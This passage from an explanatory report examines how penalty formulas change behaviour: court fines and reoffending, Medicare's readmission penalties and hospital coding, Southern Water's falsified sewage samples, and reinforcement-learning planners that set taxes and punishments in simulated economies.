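In Connecticut, the share of speeding cases ending in a not-guilty verdict rose after the crackdown. In *The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions*, Finlay, Gross and colleagues (2023) checked whether courts had offset nine more recent increases in fines and fees, ranging from 17 to 6,000 dollars, in Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. They found no consistent change in conviction rates or in sentences of prison or probation. Courts may see losing a licence, the penalty in Connecticut, as harsher than a larger bill.

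The number of cases decided each day did not jump when the increases took effect either. But most cases decided just after an increase began before it, so this is little evidence of whether officers later charged fewer people, and no evidence of what witnesses did. Some wealthier white defendants in Texas clearly did react, by moving their hearings to before the new fees began. So for a few weeks, the people who paid the higher fees were disproportionately those less able to rearrange a court date. Finlay and colleagues had to leave out the cases nearest the date to avoid mistaking this difference between defendants for an effect of the fees.

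### Unpaid fines that become new arrests

A fine can also lead to new violations. People who don't pay may face a late fee, a suspended licence or an arrest warrant, depending on the state. Someone who drives to work on a suspended licence commits a new offence, as some drivers did in Connecticut.

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Oklahoma County, Oklahoma, which Pager and colleagues first reported in *Criminalizing Poverty* (2022). It involved 606 people convicted of misdemeanours, all clients of the public defender, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. The researchers randomly chose 295 of them and cleared all the fines and fees they owed the county, from their latest case and earlier ones. The other 311 still owed theirs, an average of $1,141 for the latest case alone.

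After a year, people whose court debt had been relieved and people still in debt had similar rates of new charges, convictions and jail bookings. Those still in debt had more warrants, more new court debts and more tax refunds seized, and the courts had collected less than 5 per cent of the money this group owed. *The long-term impact of debt relief for indigent defendants* (Bing, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) followed the same people for 44 months and found that the two groups' outcomes had diverged.

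| Outcome after 44 months | Still owed fines and fees | Effect of clearing the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant in the original case | 46% | About 30 points lower |
| Warrant in any county case | 73% | 18 points lower |
| Booked into jail | 65% | 10 points lower |
| New criminal charge | 46% | No significant difference |
| New conviction | 40% | No significant difference |

The gap in jail bookings appeared only after about 20 months, probably because the county's payment plans delay warrants for two years. Bing and colleagues conclude that unpaid debt, not new crime, led to the extra bookings. A system that tuned fines to re-arrests would treat the indebted group as more prone to reoffend and might raise their fines, giving them more debt they couldn't pay. If it updated every year, it would miss the delayed arrests at first and then attribute them to whatever fine was in force when they happened.

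The experiment compared owing the full debt with owing nothing to the county, so it doesn't show how many more arrests a slightly larger fine would cause. It was also too small to rule out moderate effects on crime. After the first year, the results were compatible with debt relief raising or lowering the likelihood of conviction by about a third.

Finlay and colleagues had far more data and followed people for ten years. The nine increases roughly doubled what defendants owed, by 492 dollars on average, but had almost no effect on reoffending. The best estimate was a rise of 0.004 convictions per person per year, or 1.9 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earnings did not change measurably either. In the three cases with payment records, defendants paid no more in total after the increase than before. A city that raised its fines to reduce reoffending would probably have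 failed in any of the five states.

Some studies have found an effect. An earlier study by Tyler Giles found that one of the nine increases, a 200-dollar fee in Milwaukee County, raised reoffending. Finlay and colleagues reproduced the result with similar data but came to a different conclusion. They also found a small increase of about 5 per cent in convictions among the quarter of defendants with the lowest predicted incomes. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Reframing The Debate on Legal Financial Obligations and Crime* summarises research linking larger court debts to more reoffending among people released from state prisons. But people with more convictions also tend to accumulate more debt, so that link is weaker evidence than the experiment or the sudden fee increases.

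In both the Oklahoma experiment and the nine increases, debt had little effect on new convictions, which suggests that convictions are a safer outcome to measure than arrests or jail bookings. This depends on local law, because some jurisdictions can charge people with a new misdemeanour for failing to pay.

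## How hospitals and a water company responded to formula penalties

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays a hospital less if too many of its patients come back within 30 days of leaving. Medicare counts readmissions from the bills hospitals send for each stay, whereas counts of drug or speeding offences depend on where police look. But hospitals decide how to describe each stay on the bill, and the description affects both the count and the penalty.

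Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and its payment cuts began in October 2012. The program is meant to make hospitals communicate better with patients and coordinate their care after discharge, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Readmissions are a rough proxy for failures to do this, since some patients come back however well the hospital treated them.

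### How Medicare calculates the cut

The program covers heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements. It counts any unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge, whatever the diagnosis and whichever acute care hospital admits the patient. If a pneumonia patient goes home, breaks a hip three weeks later, and is admitted to a different hospital, the readmission counts against the first hospital.

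For each condition, CMS divides the hospital's predicted readmission rate by its expected rate. Both rates come from a statistical model that estimates each patient's risk from age and recorded illnesses. The software package readmit, which recalculates the penalties, shows that the rates differ in only one term of the model. The predicted rate uses a number estimated for that hospital, and the expected rate uses the number for an average hospital. Suppose an average hospital would readmit 20 per cent of a group of similar patients. If this hospital's number is 0.1 higher on the model's logarithmic scale, its predicted rate is about 21.6 per cent and its ratio is 1.08.

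The predicted rate blends the hospital's own record with the national pattern, according to Nebraska Hospital Association's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2024), so it can differ from the share of patients who came back. This method resembles the correction that researchers use for speed cameras, and it gives a small hospital some protection from a run of bad luck.

CMS originally compared each hospital with the national average. Since the 2019 fiscal year, it has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their stays that involve patients who also qualify for full Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A hospital's ratio for a condition now counts against it only if it is above the median of its group and the hospital had at least 25 eligible patients with that condition. The cut is then

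m × Σ s × (r − g),

where *r* is the hospital's ratio for a condition, *g* is the group's median, *s* is the share of the hospital's payments that comes from that condition, and the sum runs over the conditions that count. The multiplier *m* keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would have been without the groups.

Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023) works through the official method for a mock hospital. Of its 3,389 stays, 894 involved patients with both kinds of insurance, or 26 per cent, which puts it in the fourth of the five groups. Only its ratios for heart attacks and COPD count against it, and its payments fall by 0.34 per cent. Illustrative figures show how such a result can arise. If heart attacks bring in 4 per cent of the hospital's payments, COPD brings in 3 per cent, and both ratios are 0.05 above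 the median, the sum is

0.04 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0035.

Multiplying by 0.965, the value of *m* in a mock report for the following year, gives 0.34 per cent. The cut applies to the hospital's basic payments for all its traditional Medicare patients, including those with other conditions. On payments of 50 million dollars, the hospital would lose 170,000 dollars.

The law limits the cut to 3 per cent, up from 1 per cent in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. Hospitals have 30 days to check the calculations, but CMS does not let them correct the underlying bills at that stage. The regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, also rule out administrative or judicial review of the method.

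### What one readmission costs

Under the formula, a hospital's penalty is far larger than the cost of its excess readmissions. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example in which the penalty is five times that cost. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients at 10,000 dollars each. An average hospital would readmit 20 of them, but this one readmits 22, so its ratio is 1.10. Before any adjustment for groups, the hospital loses 10 per cent of the payments for all 100 patients, or 100,000 dollars. The two extra stays, at 10,000 dollars each, cost Medicare 20,000 dollars.

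The multiplier is one divided by the expected readmission rate, so it grows as hospitals improve and that rate falls. At an expected rate of 10 per cent, two excess readmissions give a ratio of 1.20 and a penalty of 200,000 dollars, ten times their cost. The Nebraska slides list the growing multiplier as a possible disincentive to improve. If the expected rate halves, the penalty for each excess readmission doubles, even if no one has decided that readmissions are more harmful.

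Comparing hospitals with a median also means that about half of them will always be above it for any one condition. If every hospital halved its readmissions, roughly as many would pay a penalty as before. A city with a fixed target for speeding, by contrast, can stop raising its fine once drivers meet the target. A hospital can escape the penalty only by doing better than its peers, which may encourage competition but is a poor way to tell whether care has become good enough.

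In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, 78 per cent of hospitals had their payments cut. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS* reports that 240 hospitals lost 1 per cent or more, up from 208 the year before, while 641 lost nothing. The average cut was 0.33 per cent in the group with the most low-income patients and 0.35 per cent in the group with the fewest. Over the program's first twelve years, the penalties totalled about 5.2 billion dollars, according to the Nebraska slides.

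Those cuts reflected patients discharged between July 2021 and June 2024. A hospital that reformed its discharge procedures in the summer of 2024 would have seen no benefit in that year's penalty. Because the window covers three years, each bad year also affects three successive penalties. The same delay made the city's speeding fine swing too far, but here the cap and the long averages keep any swings small.

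### The fall in readmissions

Readmissions for the program's first three conditions (heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia) fell after its announcement, and for some years this looked like a clear success. But a hospital can also keep a patient in a bed for "observation", which Medicare classes as outpatient care even though the patient may be on the same ward, with the same doctors and nurses, as admitted patients. An observation stay does not count as a readmission, and neither does a return to the hospital after one.

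Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the figures with these stays included. They used almost nine million hospital stays from 2009 to 2015 and compared the change for the three penalised conditions with the change for conditions that Medicare did not penalise. The difference is their estimate of the program's effect.

| Change in 30-day readmission rate, baseline to penalty period | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Estimated effect of the program |
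|---|---|---|---|
| Formal admissions only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points | −0.35 points |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 points | −0.76 points | +0.10 points (not significant) |

Under the official definition of a readmission, the program seemed to prevent about 40,000 readmissions a year. When observation stays are included, the rate for penalised conditions fell less than half as much, and the program's estimated effect disappears.

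Much of the evidence suggests that observation stays increased for reasons other than hospitals hiding readmissions. In the same years, Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short admissions, and under a new rule hospitals were advised not to admit patients who would stay for fewer than two midnights. Both gave hospitals a reason to use observation for all patients. Observation grew from 14 to 21 per cent of stays for conditions that carried no readmission penalty. The increase for penalised conditions was smaller, from 2.3 to 4.4 per cent, although it was larger in relative terms. Sabbatini and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rachael Zuckerman and others, which found that the hospitals with the largest falls in readmissions were not the ones where returning patients more often went into observation.

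The motive makes little difference to anyone using the official rate to judge the program, because a hospital that reclassifies patients to satisfy an auditor improves its measured outcome just as much as one that does so to avoid a penalty. As with Goodhart's banks, the statistic can become unreliable even when no one is gaming it.

It is less certain that the program's effect disappears than that the fall shrinks. When Sabbatini and colleagues looked separately at patients leaving after a formal admission, and counted any kind of return, the penalised conditions still improved by about 0.3 points more than the others. The combined comparison removes this advantage because many patients with other conditions moved into observation, where fewer people return. If hospitals only relabelled patients they would once have admitted, the combined figure is right, because relabelling cannot change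 the total number of returns. But if some of the new observation patients were people whom emergency departments would once have sent home, they would have lowered the return rate for the other conditions, which could hide a small effect of the program.

Two other comparisons also fail to show a benefit. Sabbatini and colleagues found that readmissions for the penalised conditions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the program than at hospitals subject to it. The exempt hospitals included small rural hospitals and all those in Maryland, which has its own agreement with Medicare, so they may differ in other ways. In *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* (2021), Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues reasoned that hospitals with more Medicare patients had more to lose and should have tried harder.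 They divided 1,904 hospitals into three groups, in which Medicare patients accounted for an average of 31, 48 and 60 per cent of days spent in hospital. Readmissions fell by about the same amount in all three.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the penalties were not associated with any change in readmissions, a stronger conclusion than their comparison supports. All three groups faced penalties, so the method would have found no difference if every hospital had responded equally. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the penalties may have been too small to matter, since the average cut was only about half a per cent in 2016. But a hospital deciding whether to hire a discharge nurse would care more about the penalty for each extra readmission, which the multiplier makes much larger, though many hospital managers may never have calculated that figure.

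### Patients who became sicker on paper

A hospital can also improve its ratio without changing the number of readmissions, because the ratio depends on how ill its patients appear to be. If 20 per cent of patients come back and the expected rate is also 20 per cent, the ratio is 1. If the hospital records more of their existing illnesses and the expected rate rises to 21 per cent, the ratio falls to about 0.95.

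In January 2011, Medicare's claims system began to accept up to 24 secondary diagnoses for each patient instead of 9. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, examined 48 million discharges and found that the number of illness categories recorded per patient jumped by about 18 per cent when the limit rose. Hospitals had been leaving illnesses off the form because there was no room for them. Patients had not suddenly become sicker, and their average age did not jump.

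This change coincided with the period when the program seemed to work best. In a study that adjusted readmissions for recorded illness, patients would have appeared to get sicker while readmissions stayed level, which would have looked like an improvement by the hospitals. Sabbatini and colleagues cite several studies that attributed half to two thirds of the fall in readmissions after the program's announcement to statistical bias from changes in coding. To avoid this bias, they used only the first nine diagnoses in their own work.

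The jump of January 2011 was almost the same for penalised conditions (17.7 per cent) as for others (17.9 per cent), which is strong evidence that it came from the new form and not from an attempt to avoid penalties. But when hospitals qualified for government payments for using electronic records, the number of recorded illness categories rose by 0.195 per patient for the penalised conditions and fell slightly for the others. Hospitals may have used the new software to document illness most thoroughly where doing so could reduce their penalties. However, another measure of severity, which affects how much Medicare pays for a stay, moved in the opposite direction, so exaggeration alone does not explain the pattern.

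Recording more diagnoses is not necessarily less honest, either. Sukul and colleagues found that recorded illnesses predicted readmission slightly better after the change. Fuller records can make comparisons between hospitals fairer, but they can also make comparisons over time useless. Because the penalty is relative, an equal rise in coding at every hospital would largely cancel out, but large hospitals added the most diagnoses.

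### Patients who went to another hospital

Some researchers suspected hospitals of discouraging their former patients from coming back. About a fifth of Medicare readmissions are to a hospital other than the one that discharged the patient, and this share grew after the program began. Sending patients elsewhere would not help a hospital avoid the penalty, since the readmission counts against the first hospital either way, but staff could have misunderstood the rule.

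Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, tested the suspicion with California records from 2010 to 2014. Such studies usually match each patient treated under a policy with a similar patient who was not, and the answer can depend on which of several equally good matches the software picks. Islam and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest results that any acceptable set of matches could give. They found no causal link between the program and readmissions to other hospitals. The paper corrects an earlier version that the journal retracted because an error in the statistical calculation had led to the wrong conclusion. The result covers only one state and doesn't explain why the share rose.

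### Deaths after discharge

The most serious criticism of the program is that it may have increased deaths. A patient who dies at home within 30 days counts as not readmitted, so a hospital that wrongly turned away a dying patient would score the same on the program's measure as one whose patient had recovered. In the multitask model, survival is the other task, although Medicare measures it and rewards hospitals for it through a separate scheme.

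Ankur Gupta and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Cardiology*, followed about 115,000 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals in a voluntary quality registry. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 per cent before the program to 18.4 per cent during the penalty years, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *JAMA* in 2018, using about eight million Medicare stays. Deaths soon after discharge rose faster than before for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. The increase was mainly among people who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away patients who needed admission.

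In another 2018 study of Medicare records, Rohan Khera and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They agreed that deaths after discharge had risen for heart failure and pneumonia, but found that the monthly trend did not bend upwards when Congress passed the law or when the penalties began. An earlier study by Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues compared hospitals and found that those with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly better trends in deaths.

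The researchers disagree mostly about what would have happened without the program. Deaths after heart failure were already rising before 2010. Wadhera and colleagues compared the rise between two earlier periods with the rise after the announcement, and found that the later rise was larger by about 0.2 percentage points. Khera and colleagues tested whether the slope changed at particular dates. The first method could wrongly attribute to the program a rise that was already accelerating for some other reason, and the second could miss a harm that built up gradually. Neither study had a good comparison group of unaffected hospitals, because the program covered most of the country at once.

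The result also depends on when researchers start counting deaths. Suppose that of 100 patients, 4 die in hospital and 8 die in the month after discharge. Some years later, of another 100, 3 die in hospital and 9 in the month after discharge. The death rate after discharge has risen from 8.3 to 9.3 per cent, although the total is still 12. Deaths in hospital did fall in these years, perhaps partly because more people chose to spend their last days at home or in a hospice. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties.

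Changes in which patients hospitals admit also make the comparison harder. If hospitals treat milder cases in observation, the patients they formally admit will be sicker on average, and more of them will die even if care stays the same. Adjusting for recorded illness should correct for this, but the way illness was recorded changed in 2011. On balance, the evidence does not establish that the penalties caused deaths. It also can't rule out a small increase in deaths among people with heart failure or pneumonia, which could mean many deaths across all of Medicare.

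### Penalties for patients who are left behind

The penalty can go wrong even if no hospital changes its behaviour. Until recently, the program counted only patients in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. The share of people in Medicare who instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers manage their care, rose from 19 per cent in 2007 to 54 per cent in 2025. People in Medicare Advantage tend to be healthier than those in traditional Medicare, in ways that medical records do not fully capture.

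Suppose a hospital serves 50 robust patients, 10 per cent of whom will be readmitted, and 50 frail patients, 30 per cent of whom will be. Its readmission rate is 20 per cent. If 30 of the robust patients switch to Medicare Advantage and so leave the count, the rate rises to 17 out of 70, or about 24 per cent. If the records don't show which patients are frail, the model's expected rate is still 20 per cent, and the hospital appears to have become about a fifth worse.

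Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated this distortion for 3,203 hospitals in the 2019 to 2022 fiscal years. They measured how much hospitals' ratios varied with their share of Medicare Advantage patients, after adjusting for hospital and county characteristics, and then recalculated the penalties with that variation removed. The fifth of hospitals with the lowest share of Medicare Advantage patients would have paid about $31,000 more a year on average, and the fifth with the highest share would have paid about $27,000 less. In total, between $284 million and $297 million a year in penalties would have shifted between hospitals, more than half of all penalties.

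The lower figure is for the original method and the higher one is for the method with five groups, so the groups did not reduce the problem. Congress introduced them to protect hospitals with many poor patients. They did not also correct for differences in hospitals' shares of Medicare Advantage patients, because a hospital's share of those patients is only weakly related to its share of poor patients.

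These estimates rest on the assumption that the Medicare Advantage share reflects unmeasured illness. If hospitals in areas with many Medicare Advantage patients also give worse care, for reasons the controls missed, part of the supposed distortion is a deserved penalty. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain their results. The effect also varied widely among hospitals with similar shares, so a hospital could not use the averages to calculate what it was owed.

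CMS has since decided to count Medicare Advantage patients, as HealthLeaders also reported. The change applies from the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, when CMS also shortened the data period from three years to two. In the example, counting the 30 robust patients again would return the rate to 20 per cent. The change should remove much of this distortion, but not differences in health between hospitals' whole patient populations. With the shorter period, the penalty will reflect improvement sooner, but rates will vary more by chance at hospitals that gain few patients from the change.

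The cut has applied only to payments for patients in traditional Medicare, as Quality Reporting Center confirmed in 2023. A hospital can now lose money on one group of patients because of readmissions in another. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), readmissions after sepsis will also count towards penalties from the 2030 fiscal year. Hospitals will first receive confidential estimates of the effect for two years, which gives them time to prepare and lets CMS see how coding and observation change before the penalties apply.

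### Southern Water's missing samples

Most of what hospitals did was legal, and much of it had little to do with the penalties. Southern Water, which handles sewage for a large part of south-east England, falsified its results. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, caps what each company may charge customers and lowers the cap for companies that miss certain performance targets. One target was for treatment works to keep within their pollution permits, so a company that reported failures could lose revenue.

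The companies supplied the evidence themselves. They sampled the treated wastewater leaving their works on dates set in advance and reported the results. If nothing was flowing out when the sampler arrived, there was nothing to test, so no failure could be recorded.

In its October 2019 decision, Ofwat found that Southern Water had exploited this between 2010 and 2017. Staff who expected a sample to fail stopped the flow that day, sometimes by taking wastewater away in tankers. Ofwat called these events "artificial no-flows". It concluded that the company had deliberately misreported the performance of its works and so avoided penalties under the price controls. It also found that Southern Water had failed to run its works properly and lacked adequate governance and internal controls.

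The manipulation can be very effective because it removes only the bad results. If a works would fail 4 of its 12 samples in a year and its staff prevent those 4 from being taken, the record contains 8 samples and no failures. The remaining data are accurate, and a more sophisticated formula would have given the same answer. A regulator could have looked for works with suspiciously many days without flow, or visited on days the company did not expect.

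Ofwat fined Southern Water 3 million pounds, and the company agreed to return about 123 million to its customers through lower bills. Part of that refund was money it would have lost if it had reported honestly, and the rest was compensation. The Environment Agency, which enforces the pollution permits, brought a separate criminal case. In 2021 a court fined the company 90 million pounds for thousands of illegal sewage discharges.

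Repaying the avoided charges could not have been enough to deter false reporting, because a company that reported falsely would not always be caught. With a one in four chance of being caught, it would have to pay four times what it gained. Whenever a regulator relies on self-reporting, a higher penalty for poor performance makes the problem worse, because companies gain more by reporting falsely.

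### English water penalties since 2019

Ofwat continues to tie revenue to reported performance. In October 2024 it announced that companies would have to return £157.6 million to customers through lower bills because they had missed targets the previous year. The targets still include compliance with discharge permits, so the incentive that Southern Water responded to remains.

Other changes make concealment harder or riskier. By the end of 2023, companies had fitted all the storm overflows in England with monitors that record when each one spills and for how long. In December 2023 the government removed the £250,000 limit on the variable penalties that the Environment Agency can impose without going to court. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 allows prison sentences of up to two years for people who obstruct the regulators' investigations. It also lets Ofwat ban bonuses for executives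 of poorly performing companies, and Southern Water was among the first six companies affected.

The same Act moves English water regulation towards an automatic system by providing for fixed penalties that the Environment Agency must impose for certain offences. In October 2025 the government proposed setting these at up to 20,000 pounds. It also proposed penalties of up to 500,000 pounds for which the agency would need to show only that an offence was more likely than not, rather than prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Faster penalties would let the agency punish minor offences that it rarely found worth prosecuting, but they would also give companies another reason to keep those offences out of their records.

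An independent commission led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended in July 2025 that the government replace Ofwat with a single water regulator. Ministers accepted this and set out their plans in a white paper in January 2026. They also promised to replace companies' self-monitoring with what they call open monitoring, in which the public can see the results. If that happens, penalties will be based on data that companies have less power to influence. In Southern Water's case, this would have mattered more than any change to the formula.

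## Learning systems that set taxes and punishments in simulation

Medicare and Ofwat set penalties with formulas that people wrote. Systems that learn what taxes or punishments to set have so far operated only in simulations, where those who pay are also software.

### Two learners at once

These simulations mostly rely on reinforcement learning. A program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In two-level reinforcement learning, simulated people learn how to work, trade or offend so as to keep the most for themselves, while a planner learns the schedule of taxes or penalties that produces the highest value of some social measure. If τ is the schedule, b(τ) the behaviour that pays people best under it, and W the social measure, the planner is looking for the τ that maximises

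W(τ, b(τ)).

The planner isn't given b(τ) and has to observe it in simulated workers who are still learning, which makes training unstable. If it raises the top tax rate before the workers have learned to react, they work as hard as before, revenue rises, and the planner learns to set high taxes as if they had no drawbacks. Once the workers cut back, the same rate gives a bad result. The planner then lowers it, and the workers' new habits no longer suit the tax they face. Both sides also act partly at random to explore, which makes each side's behavior harder for the other to interpret.

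In *The AI Economist*, a project of the software company Salesforce, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) steadied this process by first training the workers without taxes until they knew how to earn a living. They then introduced taxes with a cap on the highest rate, and raised the cap from 10 to 100 per cent early in this second phase. They also gave the planner a bonus for varying its choices (entropy regularisation) so that it would not settle on one schedule too soon. In a revised experiment, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) began with highly random taxes, so that workers learned to respond to almost any schedule before the planner started to optimise.

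A real government can't try random taxes on its citizens and then start again. It would also learn far more slowly, since a city that revises its speeding fine every quarter gets four results a year, while the second phase of training in 2020 used 400 million samples of simulated experience.

### The AI Economist

In the main experiment, four simulated workers on a small map gather wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, which determines how many coins they earn per house, and working takes effort. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. It can observe their incomes but not their skill. The most skilled worker learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather materials and sell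 them, although nobody had programmed them to specialise.

The planner's measured outcome in 2020 was equality multiplied by productivity (the workers' total income). Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it is highest when everyone has the same amount. Because the two are multiplied, the planner can't score well by making everyone equally poor.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned tax schedule with no taxes, the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, the learned schedule raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent. That product was 16 per cent higher than under Saez's formula, the next best.

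Saez's formula sets the tax rate at a given income as

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e),

where *G* is the weight that society gives to money in the hands of people above that income, *a* describes how incomes are spread, and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the share they keep after tax. With illustrative values of 0.4 for *G* and 2 for *a*, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 per cent.

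In the 2021 experiment, a standard regression on the simulated tax records gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. The regression assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's income. But in the simulation, when the tax rate on the richest worker rose, that worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorer workers earned less even though their own tax rates had not changed.

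For the 2021 comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave the formula the elasticity that worked best, an advantage a government could have only by trying every value on its own economy. The learned schedule still did 12 per cent better on equality times productivity with four workers, and 8.6 per cent better with ten. When the planner instead maximised the workers' average wellbeing, with more weight on those with low incomes, the gains were 8 per cent with four workers and 2 per cent with ten. In a much simpler economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is some evidence that the method works.

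With four workers, the learned schedule had an odd shape, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for anyone to explain these rates intuitively. A taxpayer who asked about a rate could be told only that it had scored well.

### Rich one year, poor the next

The most skilled worker found a way to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 coins one year and nothing the next pays only 50. If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 20 and the alternating worker still pays 50. The tactic appeared in the experiments under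 Saez's formula and the learned schedule, which both had lower rates on some high incomes, but not under the US tax, whose rates only rise.

The planner still did better than the alternatives, probably in part because it trained alongside workers who were learning to avoid tax by moving income between years. Their avoidance reduced the revenue in its training results, so a schedule that lost too much scored badly. Saez's formula covers a single year and can't allow for these shifts. The learned schedule also had benefits that outweighed the lost revenue. In the 2020 version, the most skilled worker bought more materials from the others than under Saez's formula, so more money reached them even before any tax. In the 2021 version, taxes transferred 46 per cent more from that worker to the others than under the comparison schedules.

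This is encouraging for learning regulators, but the workers had few ways to cheat. They could choose when to earn, but they could not hide a house or report a false income. The planner's score came from the simulator's complete accounts, so workers could not keep bad results out of the record the way Southern Water's staff did.

Equality times productivity also leaves out how hard people work, so a tax schedule that exhausted everyone could score well. With ten workers, the planner set higher taxes overall under the wellbeing measure, which does count effort.

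### Larger economies and a climate club

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive" because it depends on how welfare is measured and on workers having no responses beyond those in the simulation. Rawat adds that convergence in this field means only that training stopped changing the tax schedule, which doesn't prove that the planner and the workers reached an equilibrium. If several end points are possible, the starting conditions may decide which one emerges, and Rawat faults the AI Economist, among others, for not testing this. For example, a 2022 model by Curry and colleagues, with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government that set taxes, could settle into several quite different outcomes.

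Later simulations are much larger. TaxAI, which Mi and colleagues introduced in 2024, has up to 10,000 households calibrated to American data, and these households also learned to avoid taxes. A year later, Mi and colleagues reported a planner that raised output per person in TaxAI to about four times its level under Saez's formula and nineteen times its level under the 2022 US federal schedule. No change in tax brackets could plausibly make Americans nineteen times richer, so the result probably reflects the design of the simulated economy more than the merits of the taxes.

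In RICE-N, a climate simulation, regions negotiate over emission cuts. Under one set of rules, they can form a club that agrees on a minimum cut and charges outsiders a penalty-like tariff in proportion to their shortfall. The clubs held together, temperatures rose more slowly, and economic output was slightly lower. But the researchers warned that a uniform tariff could act as a carbon tax on developing regions, a question of fairness that temperature and output don't measure.

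### A rule that gives up on stubborn offenders

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the players, rather than a planner, punish each other. Each player gains by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Punishing another player also lowers the punisher's own reward.

In one game, five players each decide whether to put a coin into a pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally, so a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.6 of it and loses 0.4. If each of the four others takes an amount δ from anyone who keeps the coin, contributing pays when

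4 × δ > 0.4,

which means a penalty above 0.1 from each. In the simulation, everyone learned to contribute at penalties of 0.3 or more. At 0.2, they did so only if punishing was cheap enough for the punisher.

It's a waste to keep punishing someone who won't change, so Tang and colleagues made the chance of punishment depend on past success. Their rule divides the game into periods and counts how often the other player defects, or acts selfishly, in each. A period counts as a failure if defections did not fall from the period before, or stayed close to their earlier average, unless they were already rare. The chance of punishing a defection is then

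p = 1 − (failed periods / periods counted).

The count leaves out the first period and includes the second as a success by default. The size of the punishment depends on how harmful the defection seems.

In four more complex games, players with this method learned to cooperate sooner or more fully than players trained with rival methods. But the adaptive chance contributed almost nothing to this. When Tang and colleagues fixed it at 1, the players' total reward changed by less than 0.2 per cent in every game, because players who respond to punishment soon stop doing what gets them punished. The adaptive chance mattered only against opponents that did not respond, such as those programmed always to defect, because the punisher lost less reward by punishing them less often.

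An offender could exploit this by continuing to offend despite being punished. Under the formula, someone who defects at every opportunity is certain to be punished in the first three periods, but the chance then falls to one in two, then one in three, and reaches one in ten by the twelfth period. Suppose each offence brings in 20 dollars and the fine is 30. If the fine were certain, the offender would lose 10 dollars each time. Under the adaptive rule, someone who offends once per period and ignores the early fines is ahead, on average, by the seventh period, and by about 92 dollars after twelve. Tang and colleagues did not observe this strategy, because the opponents in their experiments that could learn moved towards cooperation instead. A company that deals with the same regulator for years would have more time to find the strategy, and more money to cover the early fines, than most individuals.

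The adaptive rule lets off people who refuse to change their behavior. The city's adjustment rule for speeding fines has the opposite flaw, because it keeps raising the fine on people who are unable to change.

In legal terms, the method also defines an offence as whatever hurts the enforcer most, a definition no legal system should copy. Each player trains a neural network to predict which actions by others would most reduce its own reward, and treats those actions as defections. Cooperation mostly collapsed when Tang and colleagues replaced this network with an untrained one, so the trained network was essential, unlike the adaptive chance.

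### Launderers who watch the regulator

Other offenders respond to enforcement by becoming harder to find. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) model this for money laundering in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*. Each bank sees only part of a network of payments. The banks train software to detect laundering and send the trained models, but not customers' records, to a coordinator that combines them. A regulator uses the combined risk scores to decide which accounts to freeze and which to keep watching. The launderers observe the freezes, work out roughly what score triggers one, and restructure their payments. The regulator learns whether a payment was illegal only after a delay.

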